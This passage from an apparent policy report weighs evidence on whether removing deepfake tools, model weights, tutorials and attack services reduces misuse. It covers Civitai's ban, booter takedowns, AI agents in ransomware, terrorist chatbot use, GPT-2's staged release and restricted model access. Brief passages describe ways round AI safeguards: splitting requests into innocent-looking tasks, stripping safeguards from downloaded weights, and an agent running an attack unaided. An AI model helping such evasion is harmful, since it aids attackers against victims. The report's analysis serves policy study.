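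A newly active contributor is someone who had posted nothing in the previous two months. Over the 23 weeks after the vote, the gaps add up to about 17,000 extra posts on Site A (roughly 23% of all posts there during the study), 2,400 in Site B's "AI-generated" category (roughly 5%) and 76,000 on the request board (roughly 15%).

No measure fell significantly. The one apparent fall, in "Celebrities" posts, could be due to chance or to users avoiding that label. The evidence for a rise is weakest on the request board. The P value there was 0.100, the lowest the test could give with only ten boards in the comparison, so Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro count it as significant. But a result this extreme would still come up by chance one time in ten. The forum had also been offline from 14 to 25 April, and posting didn't return to its earlier trend until about 19 May.

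### Two events in one week

The reason activity rose is less certain than the fact that it didn't fall. The rise on Site A began in mid-March, about six weeks before the House vote. The researchers reran the analysis from 16 March, a deadline for websites under Britain's Online Safety Act, and found similar gaps of 763 posts and 103 contributors a week. They suggest that users may have anticipated the American law or reacted to the British one.

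Deepfakes may also have been growing more popular everywhere because the tools were improving. The synthetic control can't rule this out, because it draws on sections that contain mostly ordinary pornography, which better AI would not have increased in the same way. In that case, deepfake activity might have risen without either event, perhaps by more than it did.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure mainly moved activity from one site to another, though nobody tracked individual members between sites. Some activity probably did move, but MrDeepFakes averaged only about 130 posts a week over its seven years (48,734 posts from 1,880 contributors). Even if all of that had moved to Site A, it would explain less than a fifth of the rise there. MrDeepFakes may have been busier than average towards the end, and its posts were not necessarily comparable to those elsewhere, but most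 of the extra posts must still have come from something else.

The study also can't separate the effects of the law from those of the closure, because they happened a week apart and affected all three sites. The two may have had opposite effects, if the law deterred some people while the closure sent others looking for a new site. The study also tested the threat of enforcement more than enforcement itself, because the researchers found no evidence that any of the three sites was taking deepfakes down, and Site A appears to ignore removal requests altogether.

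The study also can't separate the effect of teaching from that of distribution, because the videos on MrDeepFakes and its help forum disappeared on the same day. The researchers counted posts and contributors, not how many people learned to make deepfakes. Without the forum, a newcomer might have asked a stranger for an image instead, which would have raised the count on the request board. Losing the lessons wouldn't have affected people who had already learned. A site that closed its help forum but kept its videos would allow a cleaner test, though even that might find little effect now that people can use apps without lessons.

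The study does support the narrower conclusion that people on three other large sites shared and requested deepfakes at least as much after MrDeepFakes, the best-known site of its kind, closed just as a federal law was about to take effect. The study doesn't subtract what people would have posted on MrDeepFakes, so the total across all sites may still have fallen.

### Reddit's forum and DeepNude

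MrDeepFakes was itself a replacement for a deepfake forum on Reddit. According to Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, it opened a week after Reddit banned the forum in February 2018. Ding and colleagues describe such communities as highly mobile and list seven platforms where they have gathered. Nobody seems to have measured how many of the Reddit forum's subscribers moved. Many casual viewers may have lost interest, since they already visited Reddit for other reasons. But the people who wanted to make deepfakes soon had a specialised site, which may have served them better than the Reddit forum.

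DeepNude, an undressing app, is an early example of someone withdrawing a tool. Its creator took it down in June 2019, shortly after journalists reported on it. The program ran on users' own computers so, as with released weights, people who had downloaded it could keep using it, and copies soon spread. There is no good count of how many people used the copies.

Code-hosting sites and app stores have since removed similar software. These removals could be useful natural experiments, because download counts exist for many of the products, but nobody appears to have published a study of what the users did next.

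### Civitai's ban on models of real people

There is more evidence about Civitai, which hosted most of the known variants that depict real people. In April 2025 it stopped users from earning money from content showing real people and made that content harder to find. In late May it banned models of real people altogether. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai was under pressure from payment companies and also cited new AI rules in the United States and Europe. In *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025), the Oxford Internet Institute expected the ban to remove all of the roughly 35,000 variants in the study by Hawkins and colleagues.

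In July 2025, 404 Media reported that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 AI models of real people, according to data from Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic at the University of Zurich. Civitai had given uploaders short notice, and volunteers used the time to copy the files. A journalist who checked the researchers' list found over 5,000 of the deleted models on another hosting site.

About a tenth of the deleted models had therefore resurfaced within two months. This is a minimum, since others may have been somewhere the journalist didn't look. If the volunteers saved the most popular models first, that tenth could account for much more than a tenth of the downloads. Transformer later found that copies were still easy to locate.

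When Cui and colleagues collected their data in early 2026, more than seven months after the ban, forum members were still sharing hundreds of variants that depicted specific celebrities. Of the sexual variants they shared, 98.7% came through a single archive of files that other sites had deleted. The ban evidently didn't stop people who knew where to look from getting the files. It may have done more to stop casual visitors from coming across them, but nobody has measured that.

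*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) studied what happened to harmful image models in general. It identified 23,947 listings on eight sites, counting separate versions and copies, most of them for sexual content. Only 935 were for depicting real people, so the results are better evidence about Civitai's April rules than about its May ban.

Almost half of the listings created in April 2025 appeared on one archive on 24 April, the day after Civitai announced the new rules. Wang and colleagues suggest that the rules may have influenced where developers chose to put their models, but the jump looks more like bulk copying than many developers deciding to leave, because everything the researchers found on this archive was a copy from another site. Civitai users also added about as many new harmful models in May (446) as in April (451), which supports this reading.

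Civitai had removed 997 (12%) of the 8,318 harmful models on the archive. Few people were needed to keep copies available, since Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of the archive's backup files to 424 accounts. They also found that two companies between them sold hosted access to 3,930 harmful models, so customers could use those models without having the files.

No study has measured whether people made fewer deepfakes because of the ban. Ghosh and colleagues have data on Civitai's paid requests, but it ends in January 2025. Even if every copy had disappeared, people could have made new variants, because the underlying models were still available. People who wanted to target an acquaintance had no ready-made variant of that person in the first place.

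### Police takedowns of attack-for-hire services

The effect of removing a tool is easiest to measure in cybercrime. A denial-of-service attack floods a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Services called booters sell these attacks by subscription, starting at a few dollars a month. Their customers need almost no skill. Some are teenagers who want to disrupt an online exam or disconnect an opponent from a video game.

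*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied an international police campaign against booters. In December 2022 the FBI seized the web addresses of 48 booters, about half of those operating. In May 2023 it seized the addresses of 11 booters, nine of which had come back after the December seizures. British police also set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered.

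After the December seizures, 25 of the 48 services came back, half of them within 19 hours. After the May seizures, all 11 came back, typically in about two days. But the new addresses got 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones.

The researchers used four independent sources to estimate the number of attacks. Two were networks of decoy servers, which look useful to attackers but secretly record what they do.

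| Source | Weekly attacks before December's seizures | Weekly attacks afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| First decoy network | 45,000 | 25,000 |
| Second decoy network | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Security company NETSCOUT, attacks of the type booters often use | 100,000 | 70,000 |
| Booters' own published totals | 55 million | 45 million |

Vu and colleagues estimate the overall fall at 20–40%, although the rounded figures from the decoy networks imply a little more. The fall lasted about six weeks at most. The May seizures had no clear effect in any of the four sources.

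Even the December fall may be partly seasonal, because attacks often decline around Christmas. Two of the four sources recorded a significant fall the previous Christmas, when there were no seizures. However, all four recorded one in 2022, and NETSCOUT's count of booter-type attacks reached its lowest level then. The seizures probably reduced attacks, but by less than the table suggests.

The number of attacks recovered even though the seized services had lost most of their visitors, so their customers must have found other suppliers or been replaced by new ones. About a quarter of the internet addresses that visited a seized site also visited another, which suggests that many customers already knew of alternatives. Two services that together claimed over half of all attacks survived both rounds of seizures, and small new ones opened.

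Police had also removed only the part that customers see. APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020), which covers an earlier round of seizures in 2018, notes that the misconfigured machines booters use to amplify their attacks probably stayed online. Three days after police seized one booter's address, its replacement address was among the million most popular sites in the world.

The campaign had some lasting effects. Nearly half of the services seized in December never returned, and users of a large hacking forum no longer seemed to believe that booters were legal. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025) argues that turning booters from casual tools for teenagers into niche services for committed criminals would count as a win. That change would reduce the number of people who try, which is one of the terms in the formula for expected harm.

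A cheaper measure, costing only a few thousand pounds, may have worked for longer. From December 2017 to June 2018, British police paid for search advertisements warning people who looked for booters that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. According to earlier research that Vu and colleagues cite, attacks on British targets stopped growing during those six months while attacks on other countries kept rising. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped, so this measure too depended on continued effort.

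### Replacements from the same layer

People usually replaced what was removed with something from the same layer. Reddit's deepfake makers found another forum, copies of Civitai's files turned up on other hosts, and booter customers could go to a competitor. There is little sign that these customers learned to run attacks themselves, and most probably couldn't have. Unskilled people probably need some tool but don't depend on any particular one, so the quick recovery isn't evidence that tools are unimportant.

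On this view, the six weeks are roughly how long the market took to replace what police had removed. A replacement should take longer when few people can supply one. Booters are cheap to set up, and a website can return under a new address within hours. A free chatbot that can edit any photo on a major social network is much harder to replace. Public requests to undress women fell steeply after xAI added safeguards to Grok. This was the largest fall after any of these removals, and it happened where one company controlled the model. But some of those users may have moved to nudification apps, which ISD's count of requests on X would have missed.

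Nobody has recalled the weights of a widely downloaded model, so no equivalent test exists for weights. Civitai's ban came closest, but it removed only add-ons from one site, not the models they depend on. Even if every hosting site deleted a model on the same day, people would keep their copies, so the deletion would mainly measure how much newcomers rely on public downloads. To estimate what the weights add, researchers have to compare what people did before and after a release, or study people with and without access.

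## What users, offenders and investigators report

Researchers can also interview people who used the tutorials, tools or model weights, or read the files they left behind. Interviews and criminals' working notes can show what someone tried first, where they got stuck and who helped them, which download counts can't. Neither source has a control group, and the accounts can be wrong because people forget, boast and lie.

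### Young people who made deepfake nudes

Thorn, a child protection nonprofit, surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 online in autumn 2024 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). Two percent said they had used technology to make a deepfake nude of someone else. That is 24 people, so sampling error alone means the true share could be between about 1.3% and 3%. It is probably higher than 2%, because people are reluctant to admit to this and Thorn recruited everyone under 18 through a parent or other caregiver.

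The 24 makers described how they had come to their tools. They could name several ways of learning about them.

| How makers found and got their tools | Share of the 24 |
|---|---|
| Learned of them on social media | 71% |
| Learned of them through a search engine | 53% |
| Got a direct link from someone | 25% |
| Downloaded the app from their device's app store | 70% |
| Didn't need to download anything | 30% |

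These percentages are very rough because they come from so few people, and Thorn calls the data on makers "directional". The 71% represents about 17 people. Among all young makers, the share could be anything from half to 85%, so the survey can't show whether social media matters more than search engines. The result for app stores is still informative, because even the bottom of its range would mean that about half of these makers got the software from the store built into their phone.

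ISD traced under 4% of visits to the biggest nudification sites back to social media. This may be compatible with the makers' answers, because ISD measured how people arrived on each visit, while Thorn asked how they had first heard of a tool. Someone may see an app once in a video and go straight to it from then on.

The survey gives little evidence about tutorials. Thorn counted YouTube and TikTok as social media, so the 71% may include people who followed a video guide as well as people who saw an advertisement. When Thorn asked makers what they had used, some named AI apps and others named an older face-swap program or an ordinary photo editor. A few of them probably did part of the work by hand.

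Their motives included revenge on a bully, curiosity and sexual interest. One 18-year-old answered, "Because I was dared to." Ovadya and Whittlestone had expected finished products to draw in people with weak motives. A dare is a weak motive, and probably few people would fine-tune an image model because of one. But the app's uplift depends on how many of the 24 would have gone to more trouble without it, and nobody knows that.

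Most of the makers (65%) had shown the image to somebody, typically people at school, online friends or the person in the picture. Only 7%, or about two people, had shared it with strangers, for example by posting it on a website. Another 27% had kept it to themselves. A study of public forums would have missed nearly all of these images.

Six percent of the whole sample said someone had made a deepfake nude of them, three times the share who admitted making one. Some makers have several victims and others are older than 20, but part of the gap is probably due to makers who didn't admit it.

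The survey also predates the winter when people used Grok to undress women on X, so it can't show how many young people have since switched from apps to chatbots. In Thorn's *2025 Youth Perspectives on Online Safety* (2026), nearly half of teenagers reported some kind of sexual interaction online. That category combines deepfake nudes with shared nudes, extortion and other experiences, so the figure can't be used to update the 2%.

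### The people who write the software

In 2022, Widder and colleagues interviewed participants in an open-source deepfake project about their ethical reasoning. According to the summary in *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025), the community knew about the ethical problems, but developers struggled to reconcile acting on them with the principles of open-source software. Strict rules could also backfire, because people might copy the project and continue it outside the original community's control.

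The copying argument has some support. Copies of DeepNude spread after its creator withdrew it, and volunteers saved thousands of the models that Civitai deleted. But the argument is also convenient for developers, since it excuses them from doing anything. A copied program doesn't necessarily come with people who will help beginners, and the early face-swap programs depended heavily on such help. Developers can still decide what they teach and whom they support after they lose control of their code.

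### Ransomware attackers who used AI agents

Investigators sometimes see a criminal's whole workspace. In November 2026 the security company CloudSEK described a server that an affiliate of the Rhysida ransomware gang had left open to the internet. According to IntelFusions' *Rhysida affiliate ran ransomware attacks with an AI agent* (2026), the server held copies of the gang's encryption program, custom attack software, notes in Russian and data stolen from victims on four continents. It also held instructions for an open-source AI coding agent.

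The affiliate chose the targets and approved sensitive steps. The agent gathered information about targets, worked on the attack software and kept written records so a new session could continue where the last one stopped. Most of what the affiliate tried failed. A search of hundreds of thousands of British internet addresses for one flaw produced no confirmed success. The break-ins that worked relied on leaked passwords and an unpatched flaw in another product.

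This affiliate was not a beginner and already had a finished criminal tool from the gang. The agent may have increased the number of attempts, an effect Murray and colleagues call volume uplift, but criminals were scanning the internet on this scale long before AI agents existed. CloudSEK has high confidence that the agent was part of the operation, but the evidence from the server can't show how much the affiliate would have managed without the agent.

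The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) covers a similar discovery from October. Affiliates used AI to break into systems and steal data, with a human approving the steps, and targeted an estimated 62 organisations. This estimate counts targets rather than successful attacks, and there is no figure for how many organisations the same people would have attacked without AI.

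In other cases, investigators have to work out from the attack itself who or what carried it out. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* describes a ransomware attack that the security company Bitdefender investigated in 2026. Some parts of the attack pointed to a person at a keyboard and others to an agent working in a loop, a mixture Bitdefender had not investigated before.

*Experts warn of the 'first documented case of agentic ransomware'* (Cawley, 2026) reports that a language model ran an entire attack on cloud servers in July 2026, apparently without a human operator. The model also lost the data it had encrypted. Victims pay ransoms because they expect to get their files back, so an attacker who destroys the files will have trouble getting paid for long. The model could carry out the technical attack but was bad at the extortion, which fits the evidence from dark-web markets and fraud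 forums that getting the money is often the difficult part of cybercrime.

These four cases are good evidence that criminals now use agents in real attacks, but much weaker evidence of uplift. To show uplift, investigators would need to know what the same people had achieved before they had an agent, for instance from records of their earlier attacks. A long-time gang affiliate might leave such records, and comparing the two periods would be more useful than another description of an AI-assisted attack.

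### Evidence that open weights made the difference

Well-documented attacks that depended on open weights are harder to find. To show that dependence, an investigator would have to establish that the attacker ran the model privately, that a hosted model would have refused or its provider would have intervened, and that the attack would have failed as a result.

Investigators can rarely tell from the software's name whether an attacker used a hosted model or a private one. The Rhysida affiliate's agent was open source, but the agent is only the program around the model, and such a program can send requests to either kind. The Chinese group that attacked firewalls in October 2026 used DeepSeek and Kimi. Anyone can download open-weight models from the companies behind them, but both companies also sell hosted access.

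Hosted models refuse some requests, but an attacker who splits a job into innocent-looking tasks may never meet a refusal. If so, running the weights privately would add no technical ability, but it would keep the attacker from being watched. That could still matter a lot to someone who plans a long campaign and doesn't want to lose an account halfway through.

Open-weight models are easier to trace in deepfakes, because a finished image can carry signs of the model that made it. Cui and colleagues used such signs to attribute most of the fully synthetic images on one forum to open-weight models. A stolen password carries none, and someone who used a model to plan an attack may leave no evidence of having done so.

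### Training for Boko Haram

Interviews are most useful when they reveal help that would otherwise stay hidden. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, studied how the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram and its rival faction, Islamic State West Africa Province, use AI. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that she held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members. According to ADF Magazine, the interviewees were mid-level commanders and technical specialists, and the groups used ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek.

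The fighters received training in these chatbots, even though anyone can open them on a phone. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* says that trainers from the Islamic State taught courses in person and online from around 2023, and supplied laptops and paid subscriptions. One former fighter described the lesson in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*: "They used a projector to show how it works on a big screen." Factions then set up teams of five to 20 people to put questions to the models for everyone else.

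The group combined hosted access with a tutorial from a person. Counting users would have missed this, because a team of 20 could have supplied answers to hundreds of fighters who never used a chatbot, and a provider would have seen only a few accounts.

Former members said that AI helped with explosives, security, planning attacks, maintaining weapons and reviewing missions afterwards. Juelich argues that improvements in several areas reinforced each other and enabled some operations that would be "impossible with any single enhancement alone".

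That is plausible, but the interviews can't be used to measure it. The conflict had killed about 43,000 people since the early 2000s, and the group was making bombs long before chatbots existed. eNCA also mentions the internet and foreign and homegrown expertise, all of which belong in the baseline. A former commander can describe what he asked a chatbot and what he did with the answer, but he is less able to judge what he would have done without it. He may also have reasons to exaggerate or play down the abilities of the group he left. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) notes that Juelich acknowledges the study's limits.

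Most of the AI use she documented is from 2024, when models were far weaker than today's. Developers told *The New York Times* that their safeguards had improved since then. ASIS International calls this debatable and cites tests by Tech Against Terrorism in which AI models refused only 57% of requests based on real terrorism cases. That rate suggests that a group with paid subscriptions to several chatbots had little need to run its own model, though it doesn't show how useful the answers to the other 43% of requests were.

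### Forecasts of a major attack

None of these accounts describes an AI-assisted attack with a biological or chemical weapon. HSToday reports that the Nigerian groups' use of AI remained conventional, although some of the people Juelich interviewed were open to mass-casualty weapons. Statements about how AI will change terrorism with such weapons are therefore forecasts.

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, treats them as such. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out how it could have happened. The paper examines which mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a major attack. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack may occur.

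Falsifiable predictions are better than general warnings because the first real attack can prove them wrong. But they are about how an attack would happen, so they can't be tested until there is one. Even then, knowing that one group of attackers used downloaded weights, for example, would be little help in predicting what the next group will use.

The authors include Casper, Kamachee and Juelich. Casper and Kamachee had both written about the risks of open-weight models, so the paper is not independent support for their earlier work.

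The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) treats the subject as a problem of proliferation, diplomats' term for the spread of weapons. UNIDIR's *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025) announced a project to map how malicious groups could gain AI capabilities, then assess whether existing arms control arrangements could help. Lopez Conte's *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (November 2026) examined the spread of open-source AI among malicious non-state groups. She thinks the risks are growing and policy has not kept pace.

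The comparison with weapons holds for reversibility, since nobody can recall copied weights. It works less well for uplift, because a missile is already a weapon, whereas a group with a model's weights still needs the means to run the model and act on its answers. A map of who could get the weights would overstate the danger unless it also showed who could use them.

CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* is more sceptical. The Washington think tank considers many claims about AI and terrorism to be worst-case speculation. It expects the effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. Juelich's interviews suggest that propaganda isn't the main use, at least in Nigeria. But they fit the rest of the forecast quite well, since the fighters mostly used AI to get better at things they already did. A cumulative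 effect can still be large, which is the point of the boiling frog objection.

### Which cases come to light

Counting published cases is a misleading way to judge which models criminals prefer, because the people best placed to find misuse can see only part of it. Such a count would probably show a preference for hosted models. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, notes that Anthropic screens requests to its own models, while downloaded models have no such filters.

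Suppose 100 criminals use a hosted model and another 100 run downloaded weights. The provider detects 20 of its users, and security companies find the files of two people in each group. The published cases would then include 22 with hosted models and two with open weights. Hosted models would look eleven times as popular, although both groups are the same size.

An anonymous survey could partly correct for this, because people can report what they did on their own computers, but it would have to be very large. If 2% of young people make deepfake nudes and one in 50 of those uses downloaded weights, then one young person in 2,500 makes them that way. Thorn's survey of 1,200 people would more likely than not have included no one who did.

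Security companies' reports are biased in a different way. CloudSEK could study the Rhysida affiliate's methods because the affiliate had left a server open, which a more careful criminal wouldn't have done. Careless people may also get less out of AI than careful ones. An agent that keeps notes leaves much more evidence than a chatbot that answers a few questions, so case reports probably overstate the importance of agents relative to advice.

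The organisations that publish these reports also have something to gain. Security companies sell protection, and the first report of a new kind of attack gets more attention than later ones. In September 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 poses a major cyberattack risk. Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with it. Companies can also gain from open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and *Media Monitor* describes its chief executive, Jensen Huang, as an advocate of more American open models.

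A claim can be true even when the person making it benefits from it, and independent reports did rate GLM-5.3's hacking ability highly. But claims that go against the interests of whoever makes them deserve more weight. A security company gains little by reporting that most of an AI-assisted attacker's attempts failed, so CloudSEK's account of the Rhysida server is more believable on that point than a warning would be.

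## Staged and partial releases so far

Developers have to decide what to release before anyone knows how criminals will use it. Some have tried to reduce the danger by holding back one layer or releasing it in steps. OpenAI released the weights of its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019, and Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Biologists disputed a similar measure in 2011–2012, when the US government asked two journals to leave the methods out of papers on bird flu.

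### GPT-2's weights

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which wrote much more coherent text than earlier models. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive or abusive writing, so it published a paper and the weights of a small version but withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code. OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that releasing the model in stages left time to study risks and benefits as model size increased.

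Meanwhile, other people were building similar models. Shevlane traced what they did with these models in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis that draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers. The sizes below are in parameters, the individual numbers in a model's weights.

| 2019 | Weights from OpenAI | Weights from others |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | |
| May | 355 million | Smaller versions of Grover, a similar model specialised in fake news |
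| August | 774 million | A 1.5-billion copy of GPT-2, by two graduate students at Brown University |
| September | | A 1.6-billion model from the company Salesforce; the largest Grover |
| November | 1.5 billion | |

OpenAI withheld the largest version for almost nine months, but the Brown students' copy was available after six. The copy was generally slightly worse than the original and better than OpenAI's second-largest version. Shevlane estimates that the policy kept a model of this quality away from malicious users for about four to seven months, and calls the policy a partial success.

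Copying GPT-2 was fairly cheap. The students used about $500,000 worth of computing, but most of it went on experiments that didn't help, and one of them thought a patient person could do it for under $10,000. Google gave them the computing for free, so OpenAI's delay depended partly on what another company was willing to give away. Shevlane suggests Google had a commercial reason. Programmers write a large model's code to suit particular chips, so a copy of GPT-2 built on Google's chips would encourage other researchers to use them too.

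Many organisations could have ended the delay in GPT-2's release by publishing their own versions, but chose not to. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The Israeli company AI21 thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger of fake news, but still released nothing larger than OpenAI had. The chip company Nvidia trained a model more than five times the size of GPT-2, but published only the code. Shevlane argues that companies found it easier than universities did to hold models back, because they employ people to consider risks and bad publicity and can stop their researchers from publishing.

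Withholding GPT-2 also made some people more interested in copying it. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, told Shevlane that OpenAI's warnings had added to the appeal because "it was much cooler to do something scary". In June he announced that he had built a copy and planned to release it. OpenAI's policy staff described the risk of disinformation to him but didn't change his mind. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligent AI, then told him that releasing this model would probably do little harm, but that AI developers should get used to being cautious before they built something more dangerous. That argument persuaded Leahy not to release his copy, which turned out to be much weaker than the original.

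OpenAI also watched for misuse, and in November it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code or actual cases. It acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat.

The lack of misuse is weak evidence that the delay worked. Anyone could download the smaller versions, and nobody seems to have done much harm with those either, so GPT-2 may not have been useful enough to criminals. Salesforce released a similar model all at once, but only in September, when the Brown students' copy was already available, so it is a weak comparison.

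The staged release did produce some useful research. A team at Cornell University asked people to rate how credible GPT-2's text was on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. OpenAI said the small final increase made it more inclined to release the largest version. This comparison is open to the boiling frog objection, since most of the total increase had come with the 774-million version, which OpenAI had released in August.

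The delay also limited outside research, because only four partner groups got early access to the largest version. Rowan Zellers, Grover's lead author, told Shevlane that "the biggest danger is not releasing it", since researchers couldn't develop defences against a model they couldn't study. His team published software for detecting machine-written news. But releasing a model didn't guarantee a good defence. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the largest model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on by itself.

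*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board decide who gets early access to a model. Outside auditors would have less reason to fear losing their access if they published unflattering results. Such a board would have addressed some of the complaints about GPT-2, but it would also have had to stop the researchers it chose from passing the model on.

### Missing code and leaked weights

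A developer can also publish weights but hold back the software that makes them useful. Microsoft researchers did this in 2019 with a chatbot called DialoGPT. They were worried about offensive replies, so they left out the code that produces text from the model. Substitutes were easy to find online, and one of the researchers linked to some on the project's page, so withholding the code delayed only people who didn't look for a substitute.

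In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) uses DialoGPT to argue that selective publication is a poor way to control a technology with both good and bad uses, because anyone who knows enough to use it well also knows enough to misuse it. He recommends hosted access instead, which lets people use a model without giving them the information needed to rebuild it. OpenAI offered GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, in roughly this way.

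Critics often say this gives technology companies too much power. Shevlane replies that other organisations could make the decisions about access, or governments could regulate them. Either is possible in principle, but somebody still has to run the servers and enforce the decisions.

Staged release also works only while the weights stay private. The developer of the photorealistic image generator released in August 2022 first offered hosted access and planned to release the weights later. According to Solaiman, the weights leaked after 12 days. That was hardly long enough to learn how people might misuse the model, let alone respond.

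### The H5N1 papers

The bird flu dispute was about withholding know-how. In late 2011 the journals *Science* and *Nature* were considering two papers from teams that had made the H5N1 flu virus transmissible between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for human flu. H5N1 had killed over half of the few people known to have caught it but didn't spread between humans. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, worried that somebody could use the teams' methods to cause harm.

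All 23 board members voted to recommend publishing the papers without key details. On 20 December the government passed this recommendation to the journals and said it was working on a way to give scientists the full details, as CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011) reported. The journals agreed, although the government couldn't force them to comply. *Science* wanted a written plan for sharing the missing details with responsible researchers who needed them.

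In January 2012 the lead scientists and 37 colleagues agreed to pause this kind of research for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In February a World Health Organization meeting called for full publication. In March the board considered revised versions of both papers and reversed its advice, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

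Akst reports in *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov't* that the government accepted the new advice on 20 April. *Nature* published its paper on 2 May, a little over four months after the original request.

The board acted partly because it had decided the research was less dangerous than it first seemed, but it also had a practical reason. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) quotes a board member who said there was no good international mechanism for sending the details to people who needed them, and that no agency would take on the job. A company that hosts a model can require users to log in and can later close their accounts. The government had no equivalent control over a set of instructions, which a reader can remember or forward.

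Neither Epstein nor Holtcamp reports any measure of whether the delay prevented misuse, and it is hard to see how anyone could have measured it. The dispute may also have created what Ovadya and Whittlestone call an attention hazard, because people around the world learned from it that the papers contained something dangerous.

The US government then tried to spot problems before anyone had written a paper. A March 2012 policy required agencies to review research they funded on 15 dangerous agents and toxins, including H5N1. Epstein notes that even the 2024 rules cover only government-funded research. Reviewing proposals avoids having to take back knowledge that has already been produced, but officials must predict which experiments will produce something dangerous.

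### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic withheld more from the public than OpenAI had. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview but released neither the weights nor a public hosted version. Selected organisations could use the model through the Project Glasswing programme to find and fix flaws in important software. Willison (2026) explains in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare for the model's hacking skills.

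Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated as high or critical severity. The main bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking them, reporting them and getting them fixed. When Anthropic expanded the programme, it said it would gradually shift its support towards those later steps.

On 9 June, nine weeks after the restricted release, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the general public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that the company had recently considered all existing safeguards inadequate for such a model. Fable 5 passed sensitive cybersecurity questions to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, which Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) describes as the same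 model with fewer safeguards.

OpenAI gave everyone the same versions of GPT-2 and released the stronger ones later. Anthropic instead offered one model to two groups at once, with different safeguards for each. This is possible only with hosted access, because people who have the weights can remove the safeguards themselves.

The count of 10,000 flaws is good evidence that defenders were busy, but it comes from Anthropic and doesn't measure how many attacks were prevented. A flaw remains dangerous until somebody writes a fix and users install it. Tens of millions of servers were still running versions vulnerable to PHP2Shell a day after the emergency fixes came out. Researchers could estimate the benefit of early access by comparing later attacks on software that partners checked with later attacks on similar software they didn't check.

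Defenders also had limited time, because other developers were catching up. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, the AI researcher and newsletter writer Lambert (2026) considers Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the open-weight model that reached Mythos Preview's level of ability. Its weights came out roughly five months after Anthropic's announcement, close to the lag Epoch AI measured in October for hacking.

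### Export controls

On 12 June, three days after the general release, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). It was again releasing newer versions by September.

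The episode showed that a company can completely withdraw a hosted model, but defenders lost access along with everyone else. Nobody could have withdrawn GLM-5.3 once its weights were public.

Khawam argues in the legal outlet Lawfare that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but "only at the right chokepoints". The June directive applied to hosted access, which Anthropic already controlled. A rule about weights would have to take effect before anyone published them, and an American rule about American models wouldn't stop a Chinese company from publishing its own. Restrictions on chips could make such models harder to train, but they can't affect files people have already downloaded.

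### Laws on apps, models and manuals

These measures act on different layers, and people get round them in different ways.

| Measure | What it acts on | Example | Way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding weights | Weights | Larger versions of GPT-2 | Train a copy or wait for a rival's model |
| Hosted access with checks on users | Use of a model whose weights stay private | Mythos 5 | Use an open-weight model of similar ability |
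| Limits on apps and app stores | Tools | Apple's threat to remove Grok from its store | Use a website or another app |
| Removing variants | Fine-tuned weights | Civitai's ban on models of real people | Find a copy elsewhere |
| Redacting instructions | Tutorials | The first advice on the H5N1 papers | Get the details from someone who has them |
| Removing images | Distribution, none of the three layers | The TAKE IT DOWN Act | Share images privately |

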